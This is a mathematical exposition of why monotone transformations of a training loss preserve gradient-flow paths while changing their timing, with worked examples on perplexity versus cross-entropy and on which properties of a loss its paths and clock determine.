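# Training objectives as equivalence classes: what stays fixed when a loss is transformed or training time is rescaled

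## Losses, gradient flow and the question of what training aims at

Training a machine learning model means adjusting the numbers inside it to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how poor the model's outputs are. Engineers choose a formula for the loss, and an algorithm then changes the model in small steps so that the loss falls. People therefore call the loss the training objective and speak of training as pursuing it.

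Different loss formulas can produce the same training. Adding 7 to a loss changes all its values but does not affect what the algorithm does. Less obviously, under an idealised form of training, replacing a loss L with e^L takes the model through exactly the same sequence of states at a different speed. A loss formula therefore contains some detail that training never uses, and how much depends on the kind of training. Economists face a similar question about utility, the number they use to represent a person's preferences.

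### From one prediction to a total loss

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. The full list of parameters, θ, is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and training moves that point.

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Large Language Models*, a draft chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the network assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The per-example loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The text continues with "all",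 so the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been about 2.53 nats. The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The total loss, L, is the average of the per-example losses over the data:

L(θ) = (ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)) / n

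"Loss" without a qualifier means this total. As long as the data stay the same, it depends on the parameters alone.

### Moving downhill

The gradient of L at a point, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which L changes when that parameter alone increases slightly. Drawn as an arrow in parameter space, the gradient points in the direction in which L rises most steeply, and its length is the steepness. Gradient descent goes the other way. Each step replaces θ by

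θ − η∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number.

The loss L = x² + 2y² has two parameters, x and y. Points with equal loss form ovals around the origin, like contour lines around the bottom of a valley. Each oval is a level set, the set of all parameter settings with the same loss. The gradient, (2x, 4y), is perpendicular to the level set at each point. A point that starts at (1, 1), where L = 3, and always moves in the direction of steepest descent follows the curve y = x² towards the origin. It slows down because the gradient shrinks. The gradient is zero at the origin, which makes the origin a critical point. A critical point may be a minimum, as this one is, or a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

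This continuous movement is gradient flow. In symbols,

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

so that the parameters move in the direction of steepest decrease, at a speed equal to the gradient's length. Gradient descent approximates it. From (1, 1), one step with η = 0.1 leads to (0.8, 0.6), a little off the curve, which passes through (0.8, 0.64). Ten steps with η = 0.01 lead to about (0.817, 0.665), and there the gap to the curve is only 0.003. The learning rates of all the steps so far, added up, play the part of elapsed time, and in both cases they add up to 0.1. Numerical analysts know the procedure as Euler's method. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), a mathematical study of learning dynamics, uses it to compare continuous theory with numerical experiments, on the ground that the two stay uniformly close when the steps are small enough.

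*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, presents gradient flow as an idealisation of gradient descent with small steps, so the two are not rivals. Gradient flow is mathematically convenient because theorists can differentiate the loss with respect to time, whereas results about discrete steps need extra conditions on the step size.

Unlike gradient flow, practical training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to every step, and it often takes large steps. According to *Stochastic learning flow* (2026), networks trained by gradient descent typically operate where the learning rate multiplied by the largest curvature of the loss is close to 2, far from the regime in which gradient flow applies. The toy valley shows why 2 matters. Its largest curvature is 4, in the y direction, so the product reaches 2 at η =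 0.5. At that learning rate, gradient descent jumps from (1, 1) to (0, −1) and then alternates forever between (0, 1) and (0, −1), while gradient flow moves smoothly to the bottom. A theorem about gradient flow is a good starting point, but it does not establish what happens in a real training run.

The path of a training run is the ordered set of points the parameters pass through, which in the toy case is a piece of the parabola y = x². The timed path also records when the parameters reach each point. At t = 0.5, for example, they are near (0.37, 0.14). Two runs that follow the same path in the same direction at different speeds differ by a time reparameterization. They end up in the same place, but the loss can fall faster in one than in the other. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) also relies on this distinction between path and timing when carrying results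 from one kind of gradient flow to another.

### One performance, two numbers

Researchers often report a language model's quality as perplexity, e^L, where L is the average cross-entropy. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of how language models learn from other models, uses a typical method. It averages each model's loss over a billion tokens of text that no model had seen in training, then takes the exponential. Because the averaging comes first, perplexity is a function of L and can be computed from it without running the model again.

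Perplexity can be read as a number of choices. A loss of 2 nats gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) interprets as equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven tokens at each step. In the chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin use a language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A second model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Its perplexity on the text "red red red red blue" is 1.89, although three words remain possible at every step. The two models' losses on this text are 1.10 and 0.64 nats per word.

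The same chapter reports results for three models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The unigram model uses no context, the bigram model uses the preceding word, and the trigram model uses the preceding two. The table gives their perplexities on 1.5 million words of test text and their cross-entropies, which are the logarithms of the perplexities.

| Model | Perplexity, e^L | Cross-entropy, L (nats) | L + 7 |
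|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 962 | 6.87 | 13.87 |
| Bigram | 170 | 5.14 | 12.14 |
| Trigram | 109 | 4.69 | 11.69 |

The models are in the same order in every column. They can be compared fairly because they share a vocabulary; perplexities from different tokenizations are hard to compare. The columns differ in how far apart the models are. In perplexity, the improvement from unigram to bigram is 792, about 13 times the improvement of 61 from bigram to trigram. In cross-entropy, measured in nats, the improvements are 1.73 and 0.44, a ratio of only about 3.9. Adding 7 to each cross-entropy does not change this ratio.

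These figures come from test text, but the same formula turns a training loss into a training perplexity. A team could fairly call either cross-entropy or perplexity its training objective. Jurafsky and Martin point out that minimising perplexity is equivalent to maximising the probability that the model gives to the text, which is a third way to state the objective.

### Transformations and equivalence classes

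Replacing L by e^L is an example of an increasing transformation, which replaces L by a function f(L) that is larger whenever L is larger. The result about paths also needs f to have a positive slope everywhere. The function (L − 2)³ is increasing but fails this condition, because its slope is zero at L = 2.

An affine transformation is more restrictive. It replaces a quantity u with au + b, where a is positive. Adding 7 to L is one example, and converting L from nats to bits, which divides it by ln 2, is another. Affine transformations preserve ratios of differences but not, in general, ratios of the values themselves. For example, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies the reading by 1.8 and adds 32. If a room warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius and an oven from 20 to 40, the oven's rise is twice the room's, and it is still twice in Fahrenheit, 36 degrees against 18. But the ratio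 of the room's final temperature to its initial temperature changes from 20/10 in Celsius to 68/50 in Fahrenheit.

A transformation can change even those ratios and still preserve order. For example, someone who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water can score the drinks 3, 2 and 1. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 give the same ranking. If the ranking is all there is to record, the large gap between 100 and 2 comes only from the choice of scores and carries no information about the person.

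An equivalence class collects everything that counts as the same for some purpose. If the purpose is to record a ranking, all scorings that put tea first and water last form one class. If it is to compare temperature differences, Celsius and Fahrenheit belong to the same class, but a scale that stretched the hot end more than the cold end would not. Similarly, L, L + 7 and e^L share a class if any increasing transformation is harmless, but e^L is excluded if only affine ones are. Every increasing transformation preserves the ordinal content of a quantity, chiefly which settings are better than which. Only affine ones also preserve its cardinal content, such as one improvement being twice another. Utility in the theory of choice under risk has cardinal content.

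### Which number is the objective?

People usually describe training as having a goal. The newsletter essay *AI and the Complexity of Loss*, for example, describes it as modifying a model with the goal of making some number as small as possible. The essay also says that most choices of that number rest on an unspoken assumption that it is enough for the loss to be smaller when the output is closer to the expected one. Taken literally, this assumption means that only the order of the loss values matters.

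Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, call the algorithm that trains a model the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, defines the base objective as the rationale by which the base optimizer selects among possible models, and describes the hoped-for outcome as a trained model that "pursues the same goal as the base optimizer". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), the source of much of this vocabulary, generally treats the base optimizer as a straightforward algorithm and not as an intelligent agent. So if the base optimizer has a goal, it has to come from the training procedure and not from any intention of the algorithm.

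Identifying a model's training objective is harder than it sounds. The online discussion *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?* compares several descriptions of the objective for a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The objective might be to predict the next word, to predict it assuming the text is typical internet writing of 2019, or to predict it assuming the text is a weighted random sample from the model's own training data. One commenter picks the last and accepts that, for text outside the training data, there is no fact about what signal the model received. The same commenter thinks this is the wrong question and would rather discuss why anyone expects a given training process to produce the desired kind of model. This debate is about which data the loss is averaged over. Even if the participants agreed on the data, its weighting and the formula for each example, they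 would still have to say whether the objective is L or e^L, which the training data cannot determine.

Turner, in *Four usages of "loss" in AI*, doubts that a loss function represents a goal. He distinguishes the loss computations that physically run during training from the mathematical function they implement, and would keep both notions but drop talk of losses that "represent" what someone wants. Cross-entropy and perplexity illustrate his worry, since they are different functions and different computations. A commenter argues that thinking about loss is still useful in practice. Training tends to correct behaviour that leads to a high loss, so it helps to ask whether a bad behaviour would do so. This defence is sensible, but "high" could mean higher than the alternatives by any amount, or only by an amount that matters.

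Suppose, then, that a model follows the same path whether it is trained on L, L + 7 or e^L. One could say that the objective is L, because that is what the engineers typed. Training on L and training on e^L would then have different objectives despite following the same path. One could also say that the objective is a whole class of functions that includes all three. The trigram model is better than the bigram model on either view, but the choice matters when saying how much more the first improvement in the table counts than the second, since the ratio is 13 in perplexity and 3.9 in cross-entropy.

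The answer depends on whether training runs continuously or in finite steps, whether it is noisy, and whether the transformation applies to the total loss or only to part of it. It also depends on what people mean by an objective, which may be a ranking of parameter settings or a measure of how much better one setting is than another.

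## Why an increasing transformation keeps the path and changes the speed

Training on e^L takes a model through the same parameter settings as training on L because of the chain rule of elementary calculus. If a small change in the parameters changes L by an amount δ, it changes f(L) by f′(L) times δ, where f′(L) is the slope of f at the current loss. The multiplier is the same whichever parameter moved, so

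∇f(L(θ)) = f′(L(θ)) ∇L(θ)

The loss L = (x² + 4y²)/2 curves four times as sharply in the y direction as in the x direction. At the point (1, 1), the loss is 2.5 and its gradient is (1, 4). The derivative of e^L with respect to L is e^2.5 there, about 12.2, so the gradient of e^L is about (12.2, 48.7). For L², the derivative is 2L = 5 and the gradient is (5, 20). For ln L, the derivative is 1/L = 0.4 and the gradient is (0.4, 1.6). All four gradients point the same way and differ only in length.

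The same conclusion follows from geometry, because steepest descent runs perpendicular to the level sets, and an increasing transformation changes the value on each level set without moving the set. *On Hessian limit directions along non-oscillating gradient trajectories* (2011) states the general fact that a function's level sets determine the direction of its gradient, up to sign.

### Matching the two clocks

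Equal directions make it plausible that the paths agree, and a change of clock proves it. Let θ(t) be the gradient flow on L and φ(s) the gradient flow on f(L), both from the same starting point:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

dφ/ds = −f′(L(φ)) ∇L(φ)

The equations differ only by the positive multiplier f′(L). Now define a new clock that adds up this multiplier along the run on f(L):

τ(s) = ∫₀ˢ f′(L(φ(r))) dr

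The clock always moves forward, because f′ is positive, and at each moment it runs at the rate f′(L(φ)). Dividing the velocity of φ by that rate gives its velocity per unit of τ:

dφ/dτ = −∇L(φ)

The flow on f(L) therefore obeys the same equation as the flow on L when time is measured by τ. That equation has only one solution from each starting point if the gradient is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. The two solutions therefore coincide, so φ(s) = θ(τ(s)). At time s, the run on f(L) is where the run on L is at time τ(s).

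If f′ is continuous, the run on f(L) covers the whole path. To cover only part of it, the new clock τ would have to level off at some finite value T, with the parameters settling at θ(T). But the clock's rate would then approach the value of f′ at the loss of θ(T), which is positive, so τ would keep increasing past T.

Since the loss falls all the way along the path, the two runs have the same parameters whenever they have the same loss. Plotting any property of the model against the loss therefore gives the same curve for both runs. The curves differ only when the property is plotted against time.

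Adding a constant to L gives f′ = 1, so τ = s and both the path and the speed stay the same. Multiplying L by a constant a gives τ = a·s. For instance, measuring cross-entropy in bits instead of nats makes gradient flow 1.44 times as fast throughout. *When Does Learning Renormalize?* (2025), a study of power laws in learning, proves the multiplication case by substituting θ(a·t) into the equation for the rescaled loss and checking that it is a solution.

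Perplexity is e^L, and the slope of e^L is e^L, so the multiplier equals the perplexity and changes as the loss changes. At the unigram model's loss of 6.87 nats, gradient flow on perplexity moves 962 times as fast as gradient flow on cross-entropy. At the trigram model's 4.69 nats it moves 109 times as fast, and the ratio approaches 1 as the loss approaches zero.

Pure mathematicians use the same fact in the other direction. In *Self-Contracted Curves Are Gradient Flows of Convex Functions*, Durand-Cartagena and Lemenant (2018) ask which curves can be gradient flows of some convex (bowl-shaped) function. A curve may follow the right path at the wrong speed, and their reparameterization lemma corrects the speed. If a curve moves with velocity −m(t)∇L, where m is positive and continuous, then measuring time by ∫m dt instead of t makes it an ordinary gradient flow on L. Training on f(L) is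 the case where m equals f′(L).

The argument also holds when the velocities are not gradients. *Deterministic Gibbs Sampling via Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) has a scaling lemma for any continuous velocity field, which shows that multiplying the velocity at each point by a positive number does not change the curves. One can also describe the change in speed as a rescaling of distances in parameter space that varies from point to point.

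The multiplier must be the same for every parameter. In the valley above, doubling the speed in the x direction alone would change the path from y = x⁴ to y = x².

### The same valley on different clocks

To see where y = x⁴ comes from, write out the flow on f(L) for L = (x² + 4y²)/2:

dx/ds = −f′(L) x

dy/ds = −4 f′(L) y

Dividing the lower equation by the upper one removes f′(L) and leaves dy/dx = 4y/x. Its solution from a starting point (x₀, y₀), with x₀ not zero, is

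y = y₀ (x/x₀)⁴

for every f with positive slope. From (1, 1), each such run passes through (0.5, 0.0625). The run on L gets there at t = 0.69 and the run on e^L at about t = 0.42. The run on e^L starts 12.2 times as fast, but by the time it reaches that point its advantage has shrunk to a factor of 1.14.

Speeds can differ much more than this near a minimum. With a single parameter x and L = x²/2, a run that starts at x = 1 can only move straight to zero, but three versions of the loss move it there at different speeds.

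- Training on L gives dx/dt = −x, so x = e^(−t).
- L² equals x⁴/4, which gives dx/dt = −x³ and x = 1/√(1 + 2t).
- √L equals x/√2 for positive x, so dx/dt is the constant −1/√2 and x = 1 − t/√2.

| Time to reach | Training on L | Training on L² | Training on √L |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| x = 0.1 | 2.30 | 49.5 | 1.27 |
| x = 0.01 | 4.61 | 4,999.5 | 1.40 |
| x = 0 | never | never | 1.414 |

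On L, each tenfold reduction in the distance to the minimum takes the same extra time, which is exponential convergence. On L², each tenfold reduction eventually takes a hundred times as long as the one before. This is called algebraic convergence because the distance shrinks like a power of t. The run on √L starts out slowest of the three but is the only one that reaches the minimum in finite time.

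*Least-time Gradient Flow* (Betti, Gori and colleagues, 2026) explains why the other two never reach the minimum in finite time. When a loss has a locally Lipschitz gradient, each critical point is a constant solution of the flow equation. Different solutions cannot meet, so no other solution can reach that point in finite time. This argument does not apply to √L because it has a corner at its minimum, where its gradient jumps from −1/√2 to 1/√2.

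Their paper also shows how to read the arrival time off the transformation. They study flows whose speed makes the loss fall at a rate u(L) chosen in advance, whatever the landscape. The landscape then fixes the path, and u fixes the clock. The time needed to bring the loss from L₀ to zero is

∫₀^L₀ dL/u(L)

In the one-parameter valley, training on f(L) amounts to choosing u(L) = 2L f′(L), so u is 2L for training on L, 4L² for training on L², and √L for training on √L. Starting from L₀ = 1/2, the integral is infinite in the first two cases and √2 in the last, as in the table.

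Near an ordinary minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction, the outcome depends on the power of L in u. Betti and colleagues find that with a power of 1 or more, the parameters keep approaching the minimum but never reach it. Between 1/2 and 1, they slow to a stop and arrive in finite time. At exactly 1/2, they are still moving when they arrive, as in the run on √L, and below 1/2 their speed grows without limit. When training on L^(2/3), the parameters therefore slow to a stop at the minimum, reaching it at t = 1.79 in this valley. This is continuous time, and it doesn't measure how many gradients a computer would have to evaluate.

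### Where the slope is zero

The derivation used the positive slope of f twice, to keep the clock moving forward and to show that it never stalls. Without a positive slope, the result can fail even if f is increasing.

The function f(L) = (L − 1)³ is increasing, but its slope, 3(L − 1)², is zero at L = 1. Every point where the original loss equals 1 therefore becomes a critical point of the transformed loss, although the original loss has a downhill direction there.

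Suppose two runs in the one-parameter valley start at x = 2, where L = 2. Gradient flow on L passes the level L = 1 at t = 0.35 and continues towards the minimum. Gradient flow on (L − 1)³ reduces L to 1.1 by t = 1.2, to 1.01 by t = 15.8 and to 1.001 by t = 165. It never crosses L = 1 because, as Betti and colleagues explain, every point at that level is now a stationary solution. If the run on (L − 1)³ starts below that level instead, it continues to the minimum, and near the minimum it moves about three times as fast as gradient flow on L would at the same point.

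What happens at the level also depends on how flat f is there. Suppose that f behaves near the level like |L − 1|^1.5, with a minus sign for losses below 1. The slope at L = 1 is again zero, but it rises so steeply on either side that the flow reaches the level in finite time. The equation then has many solutions, because the transformed gradient is not Lipschitz there. The parameters may stay on the level set for any length of time before moving on, or stay permanently, and the equation does not determine which.

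A speed factor that vanishes at a single point is less serious, because a path can go around the point. *Optimization by Reparametrization* (Vega, Molinari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a two-layer linear network, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs using two sets of parameters. The overall weights of that sum follow a variant of gradient flow with a different measure of distance, multiplied by a speed factor that is positive except where all the weights are zero. The equation breaks down at that point. The paper rules this out by assuming that training starts with a lower loss than the loss there; since the loss only falls, training can never reach it. A similar assumption can't help a run on (L − 1)³ that starts above the level L = 1, because a loss that falls continuously from 2 to 0 has to pass through 1.

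The result therefore holds when the loss has a locally Lipschitz gradient and the transformation f has a continuous, positive slope, which it needs only at the losses the path visits. The slope requirement is looser at the end of the path. At a minimum where L = 0, the slope of L² is zero and the slope of √L is infinite, yet both runs follow the path up to the minimum.

### Which conclusions carry over

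Singh states the change of clock in a form that covers more than transformations of the loss. The transfer theorem concerns a flow

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)/a(t)

in which a(t) is a positive number that may depend on the time or on the history of the run. It has to be finite at almost every moment, and 1/a has to have a finite integral over any finite stretch of time. The new clock is

ζ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ du/a(u)

With time measured by ζ, the run is an ordinary gradient flow on L. If ζ grows without limit, the run covers the whole path and has the same limit point as that flow, if there is one. ζ is guaranteed to grow without limit if a(t) never exceeds some fixed bound. If ζ levels off, the run covers only the first part of the path.

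Training on f(L) corresponds to 1/a = f′(L). For (L − 1)³ started at L = 2, the clock levels off at 0.35, the time at which the flow on L reaches L = 1. The slope f′ is zero there, so the run cannot pass that level. With L², f′ shrinks to zero as the loss does, but slowly enough that the clock, ½ ln(1 + 2t), grows without limit and the run covers the whole path.

Rescaling time by a factor that depends on time can make training stall even where the gradient is not zero. Slowing the one-parameter flow on L by the factor 1/(1 + t)² limits the total rescaled time to 1, so the run that starts at x = 1 approaches x = e^(−1), about 0.37, and never gets near the minimum. A transformation with positive slope cannot cause this, because its multiplier approaches zero only if the loss approaches a value where the slope vanishes.

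Singh concludes that results about the path or the limit point transfer from one flow to the other, but results about convergence rates do not. For example, if a model uses the product UVᵀ of two parameter matrices, gradient flow keeps UᵀU − VᵀV constant throughout training, and a quantity that is constant along a path stays constant at any speed. A proof that gradient flow ends at one particular solution among many also transfers, but a proof that the distance to that solution halves at fixed time intervals does not, as the table shows.

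The transformation also keeps the length of the path, so mathematicians can choose an f that makes the length easier to bound. *Characterizations of Łojasiewicz inequalities and applications* (Bolte, Daniilidis and colleagues, 2008) studies an inequality that holds for a function when some transformation of it, with positive slope, has a gradient of length at least 1 everywhere near the minimum except at the minimum itself. The transformed function then falls by at least one unit for each unit of distance travelled, so its starting value is an upper limit on the length of the path. The original function follows the same path, so the limit applies to it too. For L = (x² + 4y²)/2, the transformation √(2L) works. From (1, 1) it gives a limit of √5, about 2.24, and the actual length of the path, which follows the curve y = x⁴ to the origin, is about 1.60.

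Chizat and Bach (2020) make the same kind of substitution in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, which analyses networks that learn to sort examples into two classes. They replace the total loss with its logarithm because this simplifies the proofs and, in continuous time, changes only the speed of training. The change in speed can be large. In a simplified one-parameter example with L = e^(−w), training on L from w = 0 gives w = ln(1 + t), while training on ln L gives w = t. Reaching w = 10 therefore takes about 22,000 units of time on L and 10 on ln L.

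Chizat and Bach's main theorem still holds after such a change. They prove that, in the limit of very wide networks and if training settles into a fixed direction in a suitable sense, training approaches a classifier with the largest possible margin among classifiers of a given size. The margin is the confidence of the classifier's least confident correct answer. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and they note that the algorithm's running time remains unknown.

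## Which losses give the same paths, and what they have in common

Every f(L) with positive slope gives the same paths as L. To find out whether any other loss does, suppose that gradient flow on L and gradient flow on a second loss M follow the same path, in the same direction, from every starting point. A point that stays still under one flow then stays still under the other, so the losses have the same critical points. From every other point the two flows set off in the same direction, which means that

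∇M(θ) = m(θ) ∇L(θ)

for some positive number m(θ) that may vary from point to point.

Movement along a level set of L is perpendicular to ∇L, and therefore to ∇M, so M does not change. This makes M constant on each connected piece of a level set, meaning a piece where any two points can be joined by a path within the level set. Near a point that is not critical, the level sets form stacked layers, each with one value of L and one value of M. M rises from layer to layer whenever L does, so near that point M is an increasing function of L, with slope m.

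*An Equivalence Result on the Order of Differentiability in Frobenius' Theorem* (Hosoya, 2025) proves this under weak smoothness assumptions. If two functions share a gradient direction that is locally Lipschitz and never zero, each is a monotone function of the other near any point. A single monotone function works for a whole connected region if all the level sets in it are connected. The valley L = (x² + 4y²)/2 has zero gradient only at the bottom. Its other level sets are ovals, which are connected, so away from the bottom, every loss with the same paths as L is f(L) for a single increasing f.

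The result is much weaker with only one parameter. A level set of x² is a pair of separate points, such as 2 and −2, so one can transform the loss independently on each side of the minimum.

The converse also shows that few changes of speed come from a change of loss. Multiplying the velocity in the valley by 1 + x² keeps every path, but no loss has (1 + x²)(x, 4y) as its gradient. For any smooth loss, differentiating the x-slope with respect to y gives the same result as differentiating the y-slope with respect to x, but here the results are 0 and 8xy. A change of loss can produce a speed multiplier only if the multiplier is constant on each connected piece of each level set.

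With three or more parameters, some families of paths are not the steepest-descent paths of any loss. Hosoya states the condition, which goes back to Jacobi, that a field of directions must satisfy to come from a loss. The field (−y, x, 1), whose paths are helices around a vertical axis, violates this condition.

### Why the measure of distance has to stay fixed

"Steepest" means the largest fall per unit of distance, so it depends on how we measure distance in parameter space. Suppose a step in the y direction counts for only half its ordinary length. Steepest descent on M = (x² + y²)/2 then gives dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −4y. Gradient flow on L = (x² + 4y²)/2 with ordinary distance gives the same equations, so the two flows follow the same paths with the same timing.

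The two losses rank settings differently. L is 0.5 at (1, 0) and 1.28 at (0, 0.8), while M is 0.5 and 0.32 at the same points. If the measure of distance can be chosen freely, the paths do not even determine which of two settings has the lower loss.

*On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) shows that, away from critical points, one can take any smooth function that decreases steadily along a flow and construct a measure of distance that makes the flow steepest descent on that function. The construction can fail at a critical point. For the flow dx/dt = −x and the function x⁴, squared distances must be weighted by 4x², which is zero at the minimum. From here on, this report uses ordinary distance.

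### Two valleys

Suppose a loss with two parameters has two valleys separated by a ridge. The loss is 0 at the bottom of the left valley, 1 at the bottom of the right valley, and 2 at the lowest point on the ridge, which is a saddle. Level sets with loss below 1 lie only in the left valley, and those with loss at least 1 but below 2 have a piece in each valley. The converse result implies that M is constant on each piece, but not that it has the same value on both.

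One can therefore transform the right valley and leave the rest of the landscape alone. Let M equal L everywhere except in the right valley below level 1.5, and there let

M = L − 48(1.5 − L)³

At L = 1.5, this formula equals L and has the same first and second derivatives, so M joins on smoothly. The slope of M with respect to L is 1 + 144(1.5 − L)², which is always positive, so gradient flow on M follows the same paths as gradient flow on L. But at the bottom of the right valley, M is 1 − 48 × 0.125 = −5, so the global minimum has moved from the left valley to the right one.

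No single function f turns L into M, because a setting with L = 1.2 has M = 1.2 in the left valley and M = −0.096 in the right. The order of settings can also change. A setting in the left valley with L = 0.5 is better under L than one in the right valley with L = 1.2, but worse under M.

The paths do not determine this because gradient flow never goes uphill. A run that has entered one valley cannot cross into the other, so no path passes through both a setting deep on the left and a setting deep on the right. Paths connect different levels of loss only within one valley or from the high ground down into one. The transformation must preserve those connections. For instance, both valley floors must stay below the saddle, and M must still rise all the way from each floor to the ridge.

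Topologists keep track of such connections with the Reeb graph, which has one point for each connected piece of each level set. *Reeb spaces of smooth functions on manifolds* (2020) explains that when a smooth function on a closed manifold has finitely many critical values, the vertices of this graph are the pieces that contain critical points. The two-valley landscape gives a Y-shaped graph. One arm runs up from loss 0 to the saddle, the other from loss 1 to the saddle, and the stem continues upwards from there. (The Y is upside down if the loss increases upwards.)

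Each loss with the same paths is given by one increasing function for each edge of the graph, with values that agree where edges meet. For the new loss to be twice differentiable, the slopes must also agree at the saddle. According to *Algorithms and topological invariants for dynamic systems. IV* (2026), three edges meet at every saddle of a function on an orientable surface, provided that no two critical points share a level. A two-parameter landscape with k valleys and no peaks, where the loss grows in every direction far away, then has 2k − 1 edges and therefore 2k − 1 functions to choose. Peaks add more edges, because the level sets around two separate summits are also disconnected.

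The paths therefore do not fully determine how the loss ranks settings. They determine which of two settings is better if a route through the graph leads always upwards from one to the other, as it does when both are in the same simple valley. They do not determine which is better when the settings are in different valleys and both are below the saddle.

### What a single path reveals

So far we have assumed that we know the path from every starting point, but a training run produces only one. A single path rules out very little, because any smooth curve of finite length that never touches itself is a gradient flow path of some loss. We can construct such a loss by choosing values that decrease along the curve and drawing surfaces of equal loss at right angles to it.

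A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It is quasiconvex if, for every level, the settings with a loss at or below that level form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight segment between any two of its members. Every convex loss is quasiconvex. The loss ln(1 + x²) is quasiconvex but not convex, because it flattens out far from its minimum.

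Gradient paths of quasiconvex losses are self-contracted. Daniilidis, Ley and Sabourau (2010), in *Asymptotic behaviour of self-contracted planar curves and gradient orbits of convex functions*, call a curve self-contracted if, for any three points visited in the order A, B, C, the point B is at least as close to C as A is. This means the curve never moves away from a point it has yet to reach.

When the loss is quasiconvex, the parameters never move away from a point they reach later. If they were moving away from a later point C, then, because they move along −∇L, the loss would at first rise along the straight line from the current parameters to C. A quasiconvex loss that starts to rise along a line can't later fall below its starting value, so the loss at C would be at least as high as the current loss. But the loss falls along the path, so it must be lower at C, which is a contradiction.

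Some curves are not self-contracted. A logarithmic spiral winds inwards, shrinking by a constant factor on each turn. The condition that Durand-Cartagena and Lemenant give for such spirals implies that they are self-contracted only if this factor is at least about 5.6. A spiral that tightens more slowly moves away from points it will reach three quarters of a turn later.

Daniilidis, Ley and Sabourau also prove that a bounded, continuous self-contracted curve in the plane is at most 8π + 2 (about 27) times as long as the distance between its endpoints. *Rectifiability of self-contracted curves in the Euclidean space and applications* (Daniilidis, David and colleagues, 2012) extends the result to any finite number of dimensions, with a bound that depends on that number and the diameter of the curve. So if a gradient path stays in a bounded region but has infinite length, the loss is not quasiconvex.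 Such paths exist even on smooth losses with a single critical point. In one example from the 2010 paper, the path spirals into the minimum and is roughly 1/(4.7 + t) away from it after turning through an angle t, a distance that shrinks so slowly that the path is infinitely long.

However, a single path cannot distinguish convex losses from quasiconvex ones. Durand-Cartagena and Lemenant prove that a gradient path of a quasiconvex loss is also, apart from its timing, a gradient path of some convex loss. The original loss must have a unique minimum and grow without limit far away. The path must also be smooth enough that its velocity changes by at most a constant times d^α over a time d, for some α greater than 1/2.

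Their proof builds the convex loss outwards from the path. Let s be the distance travelled along the path. The new gradient must point backwards along the path, so only its length k(s) can be chosen. Choosing k also determines the new loss on the path, because each small step ds lowers the loss by k(s) ds. The loss and its gradient are now defined at every point on the path, but not yet away from it.

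A theorem by Azagra and Mudarra gives the conditions under which such data extend to a differentiable convex function on the whole space. Apart from a condition for ties, the tangent plane at each point of the path must not pass above the assigned value at any other point. If k shrinks along the path, each tangent plane meets this requirement at all earlier points. The requirement is harder to meet at later points. Between s and a later point, the tangent plane falls by k(s) times the progress made in the direction of motion at s, and the assigned value must fall by no more than that.

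This is possible because the direction of motion along the path always makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the line to any later point, so the progress is always positive. Durand-Cartagena and Lemenant use this property, a slightly stronger form of self-contraction, which holds for gradient paths of the quasiconvex losses in their theorem. If the gradient shrinks quickly enough, the actual fall stays below the prediction, and they show that k(s) = e^(−bs) works when b is large.

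For a quarter of a circle of radius 1, b = 1 is large enough. The new loss falls by about 0.79 between the ends of the path, less than the drop of 1 along the tangent plane at the start. A path that turns through a right angle at constant curvature is therefore compatible with a convex loss.

The convex loss may have different level sets from the original, so training on the two losses may follow different paths from other starting points. One smooth run on a quasiconvex landscape isn't enough to tell whether the landscape is convex. Paths from every starting point give much stronger evidence, because any loss that gives all the same paths is an increasing function of the original.

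### What a clock adds

If the observer also knows when the parameters reach each point, most of the freedom disappears. Under gradient flow the velocity is −∇L, so the chain rule gives

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −|dθ/dt|²

The loss L falls at a rate equal to the square of the speed, so integrating the squared speed over any time interval gives the fall in loss. The speeds along a path therefore determine L on that path up to an additive constant.

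The earlier runs both start from x = 1 in the one-parameter valley L = x²/2. The run on L, x = e^(−t), has a squared speed of e^(−2t), which integrates to 1/2 over the whole run, matching the fall in L from 1/2 to 0. The run on L², x = 1/√(1 + 2t), has a squared speed of 1/(1 + 2t)³, which integrates to 1/4, the starting value of L². The runs follow the same path, so only their timing distinguishes them.

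This depends on knowing the units of time. If time runs at a constant but unknown rate, every calculated fall in the loss is off by the same factor, so the observer knows L along the path only up to an affine transformation. If the rate drifts in an unknown way, the observer knows only the order of the losses.

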